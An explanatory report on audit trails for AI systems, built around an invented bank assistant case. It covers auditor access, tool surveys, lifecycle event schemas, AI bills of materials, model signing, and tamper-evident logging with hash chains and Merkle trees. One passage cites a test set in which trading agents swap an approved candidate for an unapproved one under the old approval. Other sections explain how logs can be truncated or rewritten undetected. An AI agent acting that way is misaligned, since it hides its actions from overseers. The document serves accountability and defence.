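# Audit trails and audit tools for AI systems: what exists, what is in draft and what is missing

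## What is an AI audit trail, and what do auditors lack?

An AI audit trail is a dated record of what an artificial intelligence system was, what it did and who approved it, designed so that later changes to the record can be detected. It lets someone other than the system's operator check what happened. The European Union's AI Act and a growing number of standards now call for similar record-keeping. The AI auditors who would read these records work in newsrooms, universities, government agencies, consultancies and the AI companies themselves.

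*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through an invented but ordinary case. A retail bank launches BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. The bank licensed the model from a provider and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old customer-service conversations and its own mortgage policies. A model risk committee approved the base model and the training data. Engineers wrote prompt templates, the standing instructions sent to the model with each customer's question, and connected the assistant to the catalogue of current rates. They released it to some customers through a feature flag, a switch that turns software on for chosen users. Human loan officers kept the authority to lend.

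Months later, a customer who followed the assistant's guidance complains because underwriters judged the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The bank's reviewers need to know which fine-tuned version answered this customer, which template and settings were active, how the switch was set that day, whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix, and who signed off on all of it. The paper argues that in many real deployments the answers are scattered across experiment trackers, software build logs, configuration files and email threads. Even if each fact exists somewhere, nobody can put them in order and vouch for the result.

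The bank in this scenario had a committee, approvals and a staged release, yet it still cannot say whether the assistant that gave the advice was the one the committee approved. In a second scenario from the same paper, a health system uses an assistant to draft notes after patient visits, and its safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups on abnormal test results. Here the reviewers also need to know how often clinicians accepted the draft with almost no edits, which a record of the software alone would not show.

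### Logs, trails and audits

A log is any automatic record of events in a computer system, whatever its purpose or quality. BankGPT's servers would produce many. An event is one recorded occurrence, such as a model update, a change of template or an approval. A schema is the agreed list of fields, with their names and types, that every record must follow. Without one, the web team may identify a release by number and the model team by date, leaving a reviewer to guess which records match. A transcript is the full record of one model run: the messages, any calls to other software and their results, and any recorded reasoning. The bank may well have the transcript of the customer's conversation, which would show what the assistant told the customer but not who had approved the version that was running.

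Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions (data versions, configurations, test results) with accountability inside the organisation (owners, approvals, waivers, limits on use). Each approval therefore gets its own entry, with its reasons, instead of being kept only in someone's email.

"Tamper-evident" means that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. This usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. If an engineer edits one word of an archived prompt template, recomputing its hash gives a different result from the one on file. A hash cannot detect an event that nobody recorded.

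Companies already produce records that resemble an audit trail. Model cards briefly summarize a model's purpose, test results and limits at one release. Experiment trackers record settings and data versions in detail throughout training, but they usually leave out who approved a change and why. The BankGPT review would have stalled even with both kinds of record.

An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, and somebody has to answer for its findings. An evaluation tests what a system does. If the bank asks BankGPT a thousand mortgage questions today and scores the answers, that is a useful evaluation, but it only tests today's version. An audit can check whether the version that answered the customer had approval for that use, and the auditor can establish that only from records.

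The literature uses these terms loosely. The Mozilla Foundation, which ran a project on open-source audit tools, defines audits as evaluations "with an expectation for accountability". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and reserves "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit in this sense can involve both. Under all these definitions, a test score by itself is not an audit.

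### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors differ in who pays them and in what they get to look at, and the two tend to pull against each other.

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, ideally in a team separate from the one that built the system. At the bank, they could ask the engineers for build logs, read the committee's minutes and interview whoever turned the system on, but they would find it harder to persuade anyone outside the bank. Brundage and colleagues note that company statements benefit from insider access but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest.

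Contracted auditors work for a separate firm that the audited organisation pays, and they see only what the contract allows. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers of the most capable AI systems use custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Fully independent auditors have no such contract. They are often journalists, academics or advocacy groups, and they normally see only the public product, the published documents and whatever data they can gather themselves. An independent auditor could question BankGPT at length without learning which version was live in March. Regulators and government testers can have better access. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

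There is no agreed way to classify auditors. Mozilla's glossary counts both employees and contractors of the audited organisation as internal auditors, and treats the lack of a formal contract as typical of external ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out four levels of independence, from lowest to highest: review by the people who built the system, review by another team under the same managers, review by an outside firm that the audited body pays, and review by an auditor whom some other party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. It places most third-party audits of algorithms today at the third level. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, reports that over half of the documents it covers name no explicit auditor role. The review contrasts this with US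 aviation certification, where third-party auditors must complete a set course of training.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that regulation should entitle auditors to proprietary information about the data and the model, and give them the means to tell the public what they find. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). One of them, a journalist, warned that "inside access can actually be a trap" because the view from inside is so limited, and preferred to analyse outputs, since these are what affect people's lives. For many harms that is surely right. Outside testing can show that a system treats two groups differently, even without the approval history, but it cannot show who authorised the system or whether the company knew of the problem when it released it.

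### The tools auditors have

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was an early attempt to find out how auditors work. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues report that 62% of its 152 practitioners used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, IBM's software for measuring bias, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. They also report that more than 65% named accountability as an unmet need, meaning a commitment from the audited organisation to fix the problems within a set time.

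Ojewale, Steed and colleagues then catalogued audit tools. They defined a tool broadly, as any software, service, framework or other artefact that people use to conduct audits, so a page of ethical principles counts as a tool just as a software package does. In August 2022 they compiled a first list of 148 from audit studies, news articles, government reports and existing lists. Targeted searches added 181 by October 2022, and further updates added 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390. The 2025 revision raised the total to 435. The counts below come from the first version, where the numbers in the summary table differ slightly from those in the text.

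| Stage of the audit | What the tools help with | Summary table | Running text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms worth investigating, e.g. incident databases | 45 | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Setting the criteria, e.g. principles, checklists, model cards | 194 | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Controlled access that the operator provides to models or data | 13 | 12 |
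| Data collection | Gathering evidence independently, e.g. scraping, data donation | 43 | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy, fairness and the like, or explaining outputs | 126 | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organising a response, e.g. legal search, community spaces | 14 | 13 |

The columns add up to 437 and 412 rather than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. Even so, standards and performance analysis make up about 73% of the entries, while harms discovery, communication and advocacy make up about 14%.

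The categories with many tools also offer auditors less than the counts suggest. The standards category includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents and 41 checklists or other self-assessments, and only 8% of its tools include any code or data. Interviewees found much of this material too vague to work from. In performance analysis, 63 tools deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explaining a model's behaviour and 27 with fairness, while two support qualitative analysis. Several auditors doubted the methods these tools use. The most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Critics cited in the study argue that such estimates are easy to misuse.

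Interviewees reported that companies often omitted, or only partly disclosed, how they sampled data, where it came from, which model version they used and why they made their design choices. The bank's reviewers lacked nearly the same information. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data", one civil society auditor said. For-profit firms had built 75% of the transparency infrastructure, and only a quarter of those tools were open source. Of the data-collection tools, which auditors use when companies don't give them access, 74% were open source and firms had built 19%.

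Operators can also withdraw the access they grant or make it too expensive. Auditors pointed to Reddit and Twitter, which began charging heavily for the interfaces that researchers had relied on. Auditors who collect data without the operator's permission can lose their accounts and face legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool through which users donated data. Auditors in the United States worried in particular about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for research in the public interest.

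Auditors may struggle to interpret the evidence they do receive. One government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them, a problem that arises when records lack a shared schema. Another auditor worried about "whether what we see is what we think it is". The survey found no tool for managing or processing data in AI audits, and no public registry of audit reports. Its published list of categories also has no heading for tamper-evident operating records; the nearest are "documentation" and the small group of access tools.

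Many practitioners built their own tools, sometimes because no available tool could handle the scale. One internal auditor did so to control the test infrastructure, so that nobody in the organisation could seek a different verdict elsewhere.

### How far to trust the count

The study describes the field as it stood in 2022 and 2023, and its method limits what can be concluded from its numbers. The researchers found interviewees through their own professional networks and referrals, and held 22 of the 27 interviews in North America and five in Europe. They searched in English, and trials with other search engines and regional keywords found nothing new, which they take as a sign that they missed tools. World Privacy Forum's 2023 report *Risky Analysis* covers more regions, including Africa, Asia and South America, but its subject is AI governance tools in general, not audit tools specifically.

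The catalogue also includes only tools that someone has publicly listed or advertised, so a bank's private logging system would not appear. The number of tools in a category doesn't measure how much they are used, how good they are, or whether more are needed. The catalogue lists two tools for audit communication, which may reflect neglect, or auditors may be content to write their reports in ordinary word processors. It covers such general-purpose products unevenly, since it does include some, such as the legal database Westlaw and the browser-automation software Selenium.

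The way the researchers searched makes the main finding more robust than these objections suggest. After the first round, they searched hardest in the categories where they had few examples, and continued until they stopped finding new kinds of tool. The catalogue is therefore not a random sample, and its exact percentages are unreliable. But the method biases the count towards the sparse categories, which still contained few tools at the end of the search.

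The closest thing to a later count is *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 226 tools for responsible AI by the stage of a system's life they address and the people they serve. Only 82 of them, or 36%, came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Of those 82 tools, 60% addressed statistical modelling, compared with 23% for deployment and 27% for monitoring, the stages where BankGPT's trouble arose. Developers were the audience for 78% of the 82, and the communities that a system affects were the audience for 10%. The agreement with the earlier survey is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed that survey's tools as part of their own search.

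*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that most studies of these tools test whether people can use them, and sideline whether they change how anyone develops AI. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop talk that restates the survey's findings, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language. Its own benchmarks in six languages showed large differences in how well language models performed. Newer research has not settled on a method. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66% of the audits it reviewed were concepts or proposals.

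Record-keeping tools have started to appear since the survey. The OECD's public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* added several in October and November 2026. One is xsoft comply, a Korean software kit that records model calls, decisions and human reviews, and links the records so that changes are detectable. Another is Bernstein, which runs teams of AI agents and issues signed receipts for verifying a run offline.

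A listing in the OECD catalogue is weak evidence that a tool works, because the OECD does not vet the tools. According to OECD documentation, the catalogue automatically collects AI-related GitHub projects that rank in roughly the top tenth for popularity. Other entries come from whoever submits them. The description of xsoft comply states that the kit is an early-stage product and does not certify compliance.

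## What should the trail record over a system's life?

The bank's reviewers got stuck because nobody had decided beforehand what to record. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues, who invented the BankGPT case, proposed what an organisation should record, and why, at each stage of a language model's life, from its training data to incidents after release. Few organisations control every stage. The bank, for example, never saw its provider's training data, so its trail would start with the choice of a base model and refer back to whatever the provider had published.

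### Five stages, from training data to incidents

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, when a developer feeds the model a huge body of text. The developer's trail should record the source and licence of each part of that text, how the developer collected it, the rules for filtering it, and which version of the dataset went into the run. It should also identify each released version of the model and include the test results that justified its release, with enough detail about the run to repeat it. The trail should name who approved the start of a large run, who allowed an exception for a particular data source, and who chose the licence. An auditor can then ask whether the model learned from data that the developer had no right to use, and who let that data in. The makers of some open models, such as OLMo, already publish much of this as a narrative report.

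When another organisation adopts the model, its trail should record the model's exact name and version, whether the organisation downloaded it or uses it through the provider's servers, any restrictions on use, the provider documents the organisation relied on, the planned and excluded uses, and who will own the system in production. At this stage, an auditor needs to find out what the organisation knew and accepted when it chose the model. Ojewale and colleagues treat the choice as a commitment in its own right, because the organisation takes on the model's limitations and the provider's contract terms.

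However, a model's name may not identify exactly which model is running. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether models from five providers favoured an elite education when they assessed venture pitches, and repeated the test over thirteen months. One model's pattern of effects changed within a year, although its name stayed the same. No contract in the study guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, and if providers disclosed changes at all, they did so on their websites and not in the model's responses. A bank that uses a model through a provider's servers can therefore log the correct name and still not know what it was running. If the bank put a fixed set of questions to the model every week and logged the answers, it would have a chance of noticing a change.

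The next stage is adaptation, when an organisation retrains the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or changes only the prompt templates, document search, connected tools or safety filters around the model. The trail should treat all of these as versioned items. The paper's event names for this stage include DatasetRegistered, FineTuneStart, CheckpointSaved (a stored copy of the model partway through training), Evaluation and ArtifactRegistered. If people ranked the model's answers during training, the trail should record that process too. An auditor can use these events to find out whether the version that went live was the one tested, and what the tests left out.

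For deployment, the main events are DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged and ServingConfigChanged. Together they should let a reviewer work out what was live at any moment, for which users, with which settings and under whose authority. The authors want the trail to include low-level settings only if they materially affect behaviour. They also want it to record who could change the system or roll it back.

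Once the system is running, the service logs a short entry for each request and response (InferenceRequestMetadata and InferenceResponseMetadata). Other events record when a safety filter fires, the system's behaviour drifts, or someone opens or closes an incident. To protect privacy and save space, these entries can hold hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter access. Where outputs feed into decisions, the trail should link the two. The hospital in the paper's second scenario could use these links to learn how often clinicians accepted a draft note unchanged. For an incident, the trail should show when somebody noticed it, who handled it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. The auditor can then judge whether the system stayed within its approved limits and how long the organisation knew of a problem before acting.

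### Why decisions get their own events

Alongside the technical events, Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds of event that only people can write. An Approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a release or a wider rollout. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or scope. In an Attestation, somebody vouches for a statement, such as that the licences are in order or the evaluation is complete. Each records the person responsible, the reasons or statement, the model or deployment concerned, any limits, and the supporting documents.

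The technical log should include committee decisions, even though committees already write minutes. The main reason is that reviewers often need to know whether an engineer changed the system before or after getting permission, which is much easier to establish if both events carry the same identifiers and sit in the same sequence. Reviewers can also check whether a change stayed within the limits of its approval. If an approval covers only web customers, for example, a later RolloutChanged event that adds the mobile app stands out. And if the rules require every approval to be logged, a missing approval is a finding, whereas a reviewer who can't find an approval in email has learned very little.

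None of these records makes a decision sound or a statement true. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes clear that a signature only ties a claim to whoever made it. If the claim turns out to be false, others can trust that person or company less. A busy manager can also type "risk acceptable" into the reasons field eighty times a year. The trail would preserve all eighty entries, so a reviewer might at least notice the repetition.

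### Capture, store and use

The proposed design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters record relevant events from inside the software that engineers already use for training, release and operation. People enter their decisions separately, using the same identifiers.

The store layer keeps events in a log that software can only add to. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can edit the log unnoticed. An organisation could use a database with write-once settings, files with an outside timestamp, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several companies. Companies that won't share raw logs can instead publish signed pointers with a few harmless fields, such as a version number and a file hash. BankGPT's provider could then help the bank's auditor confirm which model it had supplied without disclosing its training records.

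The use layer consists of the auditor's tools for checking the hashes, retrieving every event for one model or deployment, comparing two releases, and exporting a limited set of records as evidence. The trail can also record each export as an event, so that the organisation knows who inspected what. At scale this layer will need the most work, because a busy service can generate millions of records, too many for an auditor to read one by one.

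Ojewale and colleagues also wrote llm-audit-trail, an open-source Python library that implements a representative part of the design. It captures training runs that use software from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and requests to services built with FastAPI, a web framework. People record their decisions in the same file with three typed commands: approve, waive and attest. A verifier recomputes the hashes and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is.

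The paper describes the library as a proof of concept. The library has no protection for confidential data, so a company would have to add its own access controls and encryption. The paper calls the integration effort modest but gives no timings and no account of an organisation using the library. It leaves field experiments to future research, including tests of whether people behave differently when a trail exists. No field trial of the library appears to have been published by December 2026, and the case that such a trail would help an investigation still rests on reasoning about scenarios.

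### The core schema and sector profiles

Every event has the same twelve fields, one of which is optional. The paper lists the fields without defining each one, so the meanings of `system` and `actor` below are the natural readings of those names. The right-hand column gives example values for an invented event at the bank.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | Unique identifier of the record | evt-0005 |
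| `timestamp` | Date and time in a standard format | 2026-03-09T16:42:00Z |
| `system` | The software or service concerned | mortgage-assistant |
| `actor` | The person or program that acted | on-call engineer 31 |
| `event_type` | The kind of event | ServingConfigChanged |
| `model_id` | The model version | bankgpt-1.2 |
| `dataset_id` | The dataset version, where relevant | (empty) |
| `deployment_id` | The particular live installation | web-01 |
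| `details` | Everything specific to this kind of event | template T7 replaced with T8 |
| `prev_hash` | Hash of the previous record | 9c41… |
| `curr_hash` | Hash of this record, computed together with the previous one | e07b… |
| `sig` | Optional digital signature of the writer | (empty) |

A core this small is easy to adopt, but it leaves prompt templates, the limits on an approval and the reference to a customer's conversation to `details`, where the writer can record them in any form. Two banks could both follow the schema and still describe a template change so differently that no common tool could find it in both trails.

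Sector profiles are supposed to fix this. A profile keeps the core and adds required fields and rules for one kind of use. The paper suggests that a profile for high-risk systems might forbid any DeploymentCompleted event without an earlier Approval that covers it, or require drift checks at set intervals. It leaves policymakers and standards bodies to draft the real profiles.

An auditor can apply such a rule after a release to find violations, or the release software can apply it beforehand and block the release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes gates that block a release if, for example, the system's documentation lists a hazard but not what has been done about it. Prevention is better where it is practical, though an emergency fix at night may need a waiver to bypass the gate.

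The approval also has to match the exact file that is deployed. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a paper on AI agents that develop trading strategies, includes a test set of 44 records for auditors to examine. In 14 of them, a different candidate replaced the approved one and the system locked it in under the old approval. In another 14, the system blocked the swap. A rule that checks only for an approval with the right name and an earlier date would pass the first group. Comparing the hashes of the approved and deployed files would catch them.

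### The mortgage case in eight records

Suppose the bank had kept a trail. The table shows eight invented records from it, with the identifiers and hashes left out.

| No. | Time (2026) | Event | Actor | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 Jan, 10:00 | Approval | Model risk committee | Base model and customer-service dataset, for fine-tuning |
| 2 | 26 Jan, 18:20 | Evaluation | Test software | bankgpt-1.2 with template T7; 93% of 1,000 mortgage questions answered acceptably; no questions on irregular income |
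| 3 | 2 Feb, 11:15 | Approval | Head of model risk | bankgpt-1.2 with T7, for up to 10% of web customers; may explain products but not recommend one |
| 4 | 3 Feb, 08:00 | DeploymentCompleted | Release software | bankgpt-1.2 with T7, 10% of web customers |
| 5 | 9 Mar, 16:42 | ServingConfigChanged | On-call engineer | T7 replaced with T8; reason given: "answers too vague" |
| 6 | 10 Mar, 19:05 | InferenceResponseMetadata | Web service | Hash of the answer to this customer; pointer to the transcript |
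| 7 | 12 Mar, 09:30 | RiskWaiver | Head of digital channels | T8 may run without a new evaluation until 26 March |
| 8 | 8 Jun, 14:10 | IncidentOpened | Complaints team | Customer reports an unsuitable recommendation; refers to record 6 |

The reviewers can now answer most of their original questions. Version 1.2 dealt with the customer, using template T8. An engineer had introduced T8 the previous afternoon with no approval on file, as the February approval covered only T7. The waiver came two days after the conversation. The reviewers also know whom to interview, and that the January tests covered neither the new template nor customers with irregular incomes.

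A check against the paper's sample rule would have found nothing wrong. The deployment in record 4 follows and matches the approval in record 3. The problem came from the configuration change in record 5, which the rule does not cover because it applies only to deployments. A profile for banks would need a second rule requiring approval for any change of prompt template. Such rules have a general weakness because somebody has to guess in advance which kinds of change will matter.

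The trail leaves other questions open, and the customer cares most about whether the switch from T7 to T8 caused the bad advice. T8 went live before the advice was given, but T7 might have produced the same advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail gives the sequence of events but does not show that one caused another. The bank can still use the trail to decide what to test. If it kept the model and both templates, it could run the customer's questions through the model a few hundred times with each template. A large difference between the two sets of answers would be good evidence that the new template mattered, although the model's answers vary from run to run, so nobody could be certain about this one conversation.

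The records also don't show whether the head of digital channels had the authority to grant the waiver. That person may insist that the two of them agreed it by phone on 9 March. The schema's only timestamp shows when somebody wrote the waiver down, and the date of the decision appears only if the writer put it in `details`. Reviewers can use the hash in record 6 to confirm that a stored transcript is the original, but they can't recover the transcript from the hash if the bank has deleted it. There may also have been other changes that nobody logged.

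### What model cards, inventories and signatures add

A model card is useful evidence of what a developer knew, or at least published, at the time of release. If the provider's card had warned against using the base model for financial advice, the bank's committee would have had to justify that use. But an auditor often can't establish which model the card describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Its forty-page system card, a longer type of model card that covers a whole system, reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card did not specify which of them had produced the scores, so outsiders could not tell.

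The cards in *Blueprints of Trust* come closer to a trail. The release software generates and signs a new machine-readable card for each version, so a reviewer can compare one release with the next. Changes between releases, like the bank's switch to T8, could still go unrecorded unless they also triggered a new card.

Inventories record what a system is made of. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, a company with good inventories can quickly find every product that depends on it. The two main formats with AI fields are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Companies tend to prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities.

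*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group of more than 90 people considered 103 possible fields for SPDX and kept 36. The fields cover a model's origin, training and known risks, and a dataset's sources, processing and biases. They were added in version 3.0 in April 2024, after the 2021 ISO edition of SPDX. The group cared more about adoption than completeness, so it made only five fields compulsory for models and six for datasets. Unlike the audit-trail library, the specification has had some practical testing, through ten interviews with practitioners and a case study at a multinational company.

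Governments have also set out what an inventory should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists fifty minimum elements in seven clusters, from the hash of the model file to the origin of each dataset. The list is voluntary, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency's notice of 13 May, says the list will probably change as the technology does. None of the fifty elements records an approval, a waiver or the name of the person who authorised the system's use. The inventory has a place for a signature, but only for whoever compiled it. BankGPT's inventory would have listed every part of the assistant correctly but would not have helped with record 5 or record 7.

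Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated such inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Required fields were always present, but these include items such as the format version and a serial number, which don't describe the model. The fields that come from model cards, such as limitations and evaluation results, averaged under 20%, and only 39% of the inventories named a dataset. The researchers used a tool that reads public pages, so publishers may hold more information than the scores suggest, but an outside auditor would also have only the public pages.

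Better tools could help where the information exists. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) reports that software for producing SPDX 3.0 inventories is still scarce, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes low adoption to immature tools, competing formats and the manual work of keeping inventories current. Pepe and D'Amici's generator draws on an experiment tracker and uses language models to help fill in the inventory. This saves labour, but an auditor should give less weight to an entry that a language model inferred than to one that the training software recorded at the time.

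Model signing has the narrower purpose of showing whether the files on the bank's servers are the ones the provider released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common format, in which the producer signs a manifest that lists a hash for every file in the model. If the user's copies give the same hashes and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the files since the producer signed them. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has worked with Google's Kaggle on signing models automatically at upload.

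In an audit trail, the manifest identifies the exact model files, which a name like "bankgpt-1.2" does not. An approval that cites the manifest's hash covers only those files. A signature does not show that the model is accurate, fair or approved for a given use. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

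Signing also helps only if the user runs the signed files. Many users first quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, which changes the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is named after this problem. CoSAI treats anyone who alters a model as a producer, who must sign the new version. If the bank had quantised its model, it would have needed a new signature and a new Evaluation event, because the January tests would not have covered the new files.

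## How can an auditor tell whether records were altered or left out?

The bank keeps the eight records in the mortgage case, and they embarrass several of its staff. The engineer who changed the prompt template and the manager who later excused the change might both want the dates to be different. Before relying on such a trail, an auditor needs grounds for believing that nobody has edited, removed or backdated records, and that the relevant events were recorded at all. Cryptography works well against tampering with existing records, as long as someone outside the bank holds a small piece of evidence, but it does much less to ensure that the relevant events were recorded.

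### The hash chain and its loose end

The linked hashes in the bank's trail form a hash chain. If H is the hash function (usually SHA-256, with an output of 256 bits), the hash of record n is

h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1))

Each hash covers its own record and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier record as well. The first record has no predecessor, so its hash uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

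The example below shows a shortened trail of four records. Somebody later changes the date in the third record from 9 to 12 March, so that the new prompt template seems to have gone live on the day of the waiver. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| n | Record | Hash on file | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Feb: T7 approved | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 3 Feb: T7 live | b82c | b82c |
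| 3 | ~~9 Mar~~ 12 Mar: T8 live | 60d9 | e417 |
| 4 | 12 Mar: waiver for T8 | 1c7e | 95b0 |

A verifier recomputes each record's hash in order. The first two match the file, but the third is now e417, while the file has 60d9. If the culprit also replaces 60d9 with e417, record 3 passes but record 4 fails, because the bank's software computed record 4's hash from 60d9.

Anyone who can write to the file can hide a change by recomputing every hash from the altered record to the end. SHA-256 is public and needs no secret, and a laptop can compute a million hashes in seconds. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in that layer's log. The chain catches accidental corruption and tampering by people without full access, but not a rewrite by whoever administers the log.

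Deleting records from the end of the chain is even easier. If someone deletes record 4, the other three still form a valid chain, so nothing has to be recomputed. Cryptographers call this a truncation attack, a name that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) traces to work by Ma and Tsudik.

Replaying a hash chain on its own can't show whether records were cut from the end, and it exposes an alteration only if whoever made it didn't recompute the hashes. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what the chain can do when they write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Their verifier reports how many events it checked, but an auditor can use that number to detect truncation only if they know how many events to expect.

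*CATP* (2026), a paper on authorising and recording the actions of AI agents, started with a chain of 600 entries and cut it once to 550 and once to 350. Both shortened files passed the local check. An auditor who had kept a fingerprint of the first 400 entries caught the cut to 350, because the fingerprint can't be recomputed from 350 entries, but missed the cut to 550. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The plain chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last event, which has no later event to check it against.

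The remedy is to keep a recent hash and the number of records somewhere the operator can't reach. If the bank had sent "1c7e, 4 records" to its auditor on 12 March, a check in June would have revealed both the edit and the deletion. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with outside services. With that addition, their claim holds for everything up to the last hash lodged, but later records could still be altered or deleted without detection.

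The outside copy needs very little storage. In *CATP*, the bundle for the outside party is at most 192 bytes, however long the log. But the released tool only prepares these bundles and doesn't publish them on a schedule. *BioFirewall* provides a connection point for an outside store but doesn't run one. An auditor should ask early on who holds the hashes, since a log can be advertised as "tamper-evident" even when nobody does.

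### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

A digital signature adds a secret, a private key held by the signer. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly these bytes. If the members of the bank's risk committee sign their approvals, an engineer who can write to the file can't forge one without a member's private key.

The protection fails if an intruder takes over the machine that holds the key. Forward-secure schemes limit the damage by replacing the key at short intervals and destroying the old ones, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge records from earlier intervals. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents XLog, a system that computes a tag over the whole log. The paper proves that even if an attacker can modify the stored logs at will, an auditor will detect truncation and forged entries and can still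 identify the intact records before the damage.

The bank owns the signing keys, so it can sign a rewritten trail as easily as the original. But signatures make it hard for the bank to disown anything it has already handed over. If the auditor holds a signed hash from March and the bank produces a signed trail in June that is inconsistent with it, the bank has to explain why it signed two contradictory statements.

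A trusted timestamp from an outside authority shows that a record existed no later than a given time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites the RFC 3161 specification for this purpose. Under RFC 3161, an organisation sends the authority a hash of the record, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time, without ever seeing the record. A manager who wrote a waiver only after the complaint in June could not get a token dated March. But a manager could get tokens in March for two documents, one granting the waiver and one refusing it, and later produce whichever suited.

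Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions for a set period, which protects well against mistakes and most insiders. An auditor still has to trust whoever administers the storage, and trust that the bank didn't keep a second, undisclosed store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the general point that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still leaves the auditor trusting the operator.

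### Merkle trees: checking one record among millions

To check one record in a chain, an auditor needs every later record up to the hash that an outsider holds. At a busy service that may mean millions of records, many of them confidential. A Merkle tree needs far less. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For the bank's eight records the tree looks like this, where H5-6, for example, is the hash of the hashes of records 5 and 6:

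```
                    root
                /          \
           H1-4              H5-8
          /    \            /    \
      H1-2     H3-4     H5-6     H7-8
      /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
     1    2   3    4   5    6   7    8
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to know whether record 5, the switch to template T8, was in the log. The bank supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 6, H7-8 and H1-4. The auditor then takes four steps:

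1. Hash record 5.
2. Combine the result with the hash of record 6, which gives H5-6.
3. Combine H5-6 with H7-8, which gives H5-8.
4. Combine H1-4 with H5-8 and compare the result with the root.

If the two agree, this inclusion proof shows that record 5 was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor doesn't see the other seven records, although someone could guess the content of a short, predictable record and confirm the guess by hashing it. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 records (2 to the power of 20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

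*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* adds a safeguard to this construction. The software puts a byte with the value 0 before each record and a byte with the value 1 before each pair of hashes, so an attacker can't pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

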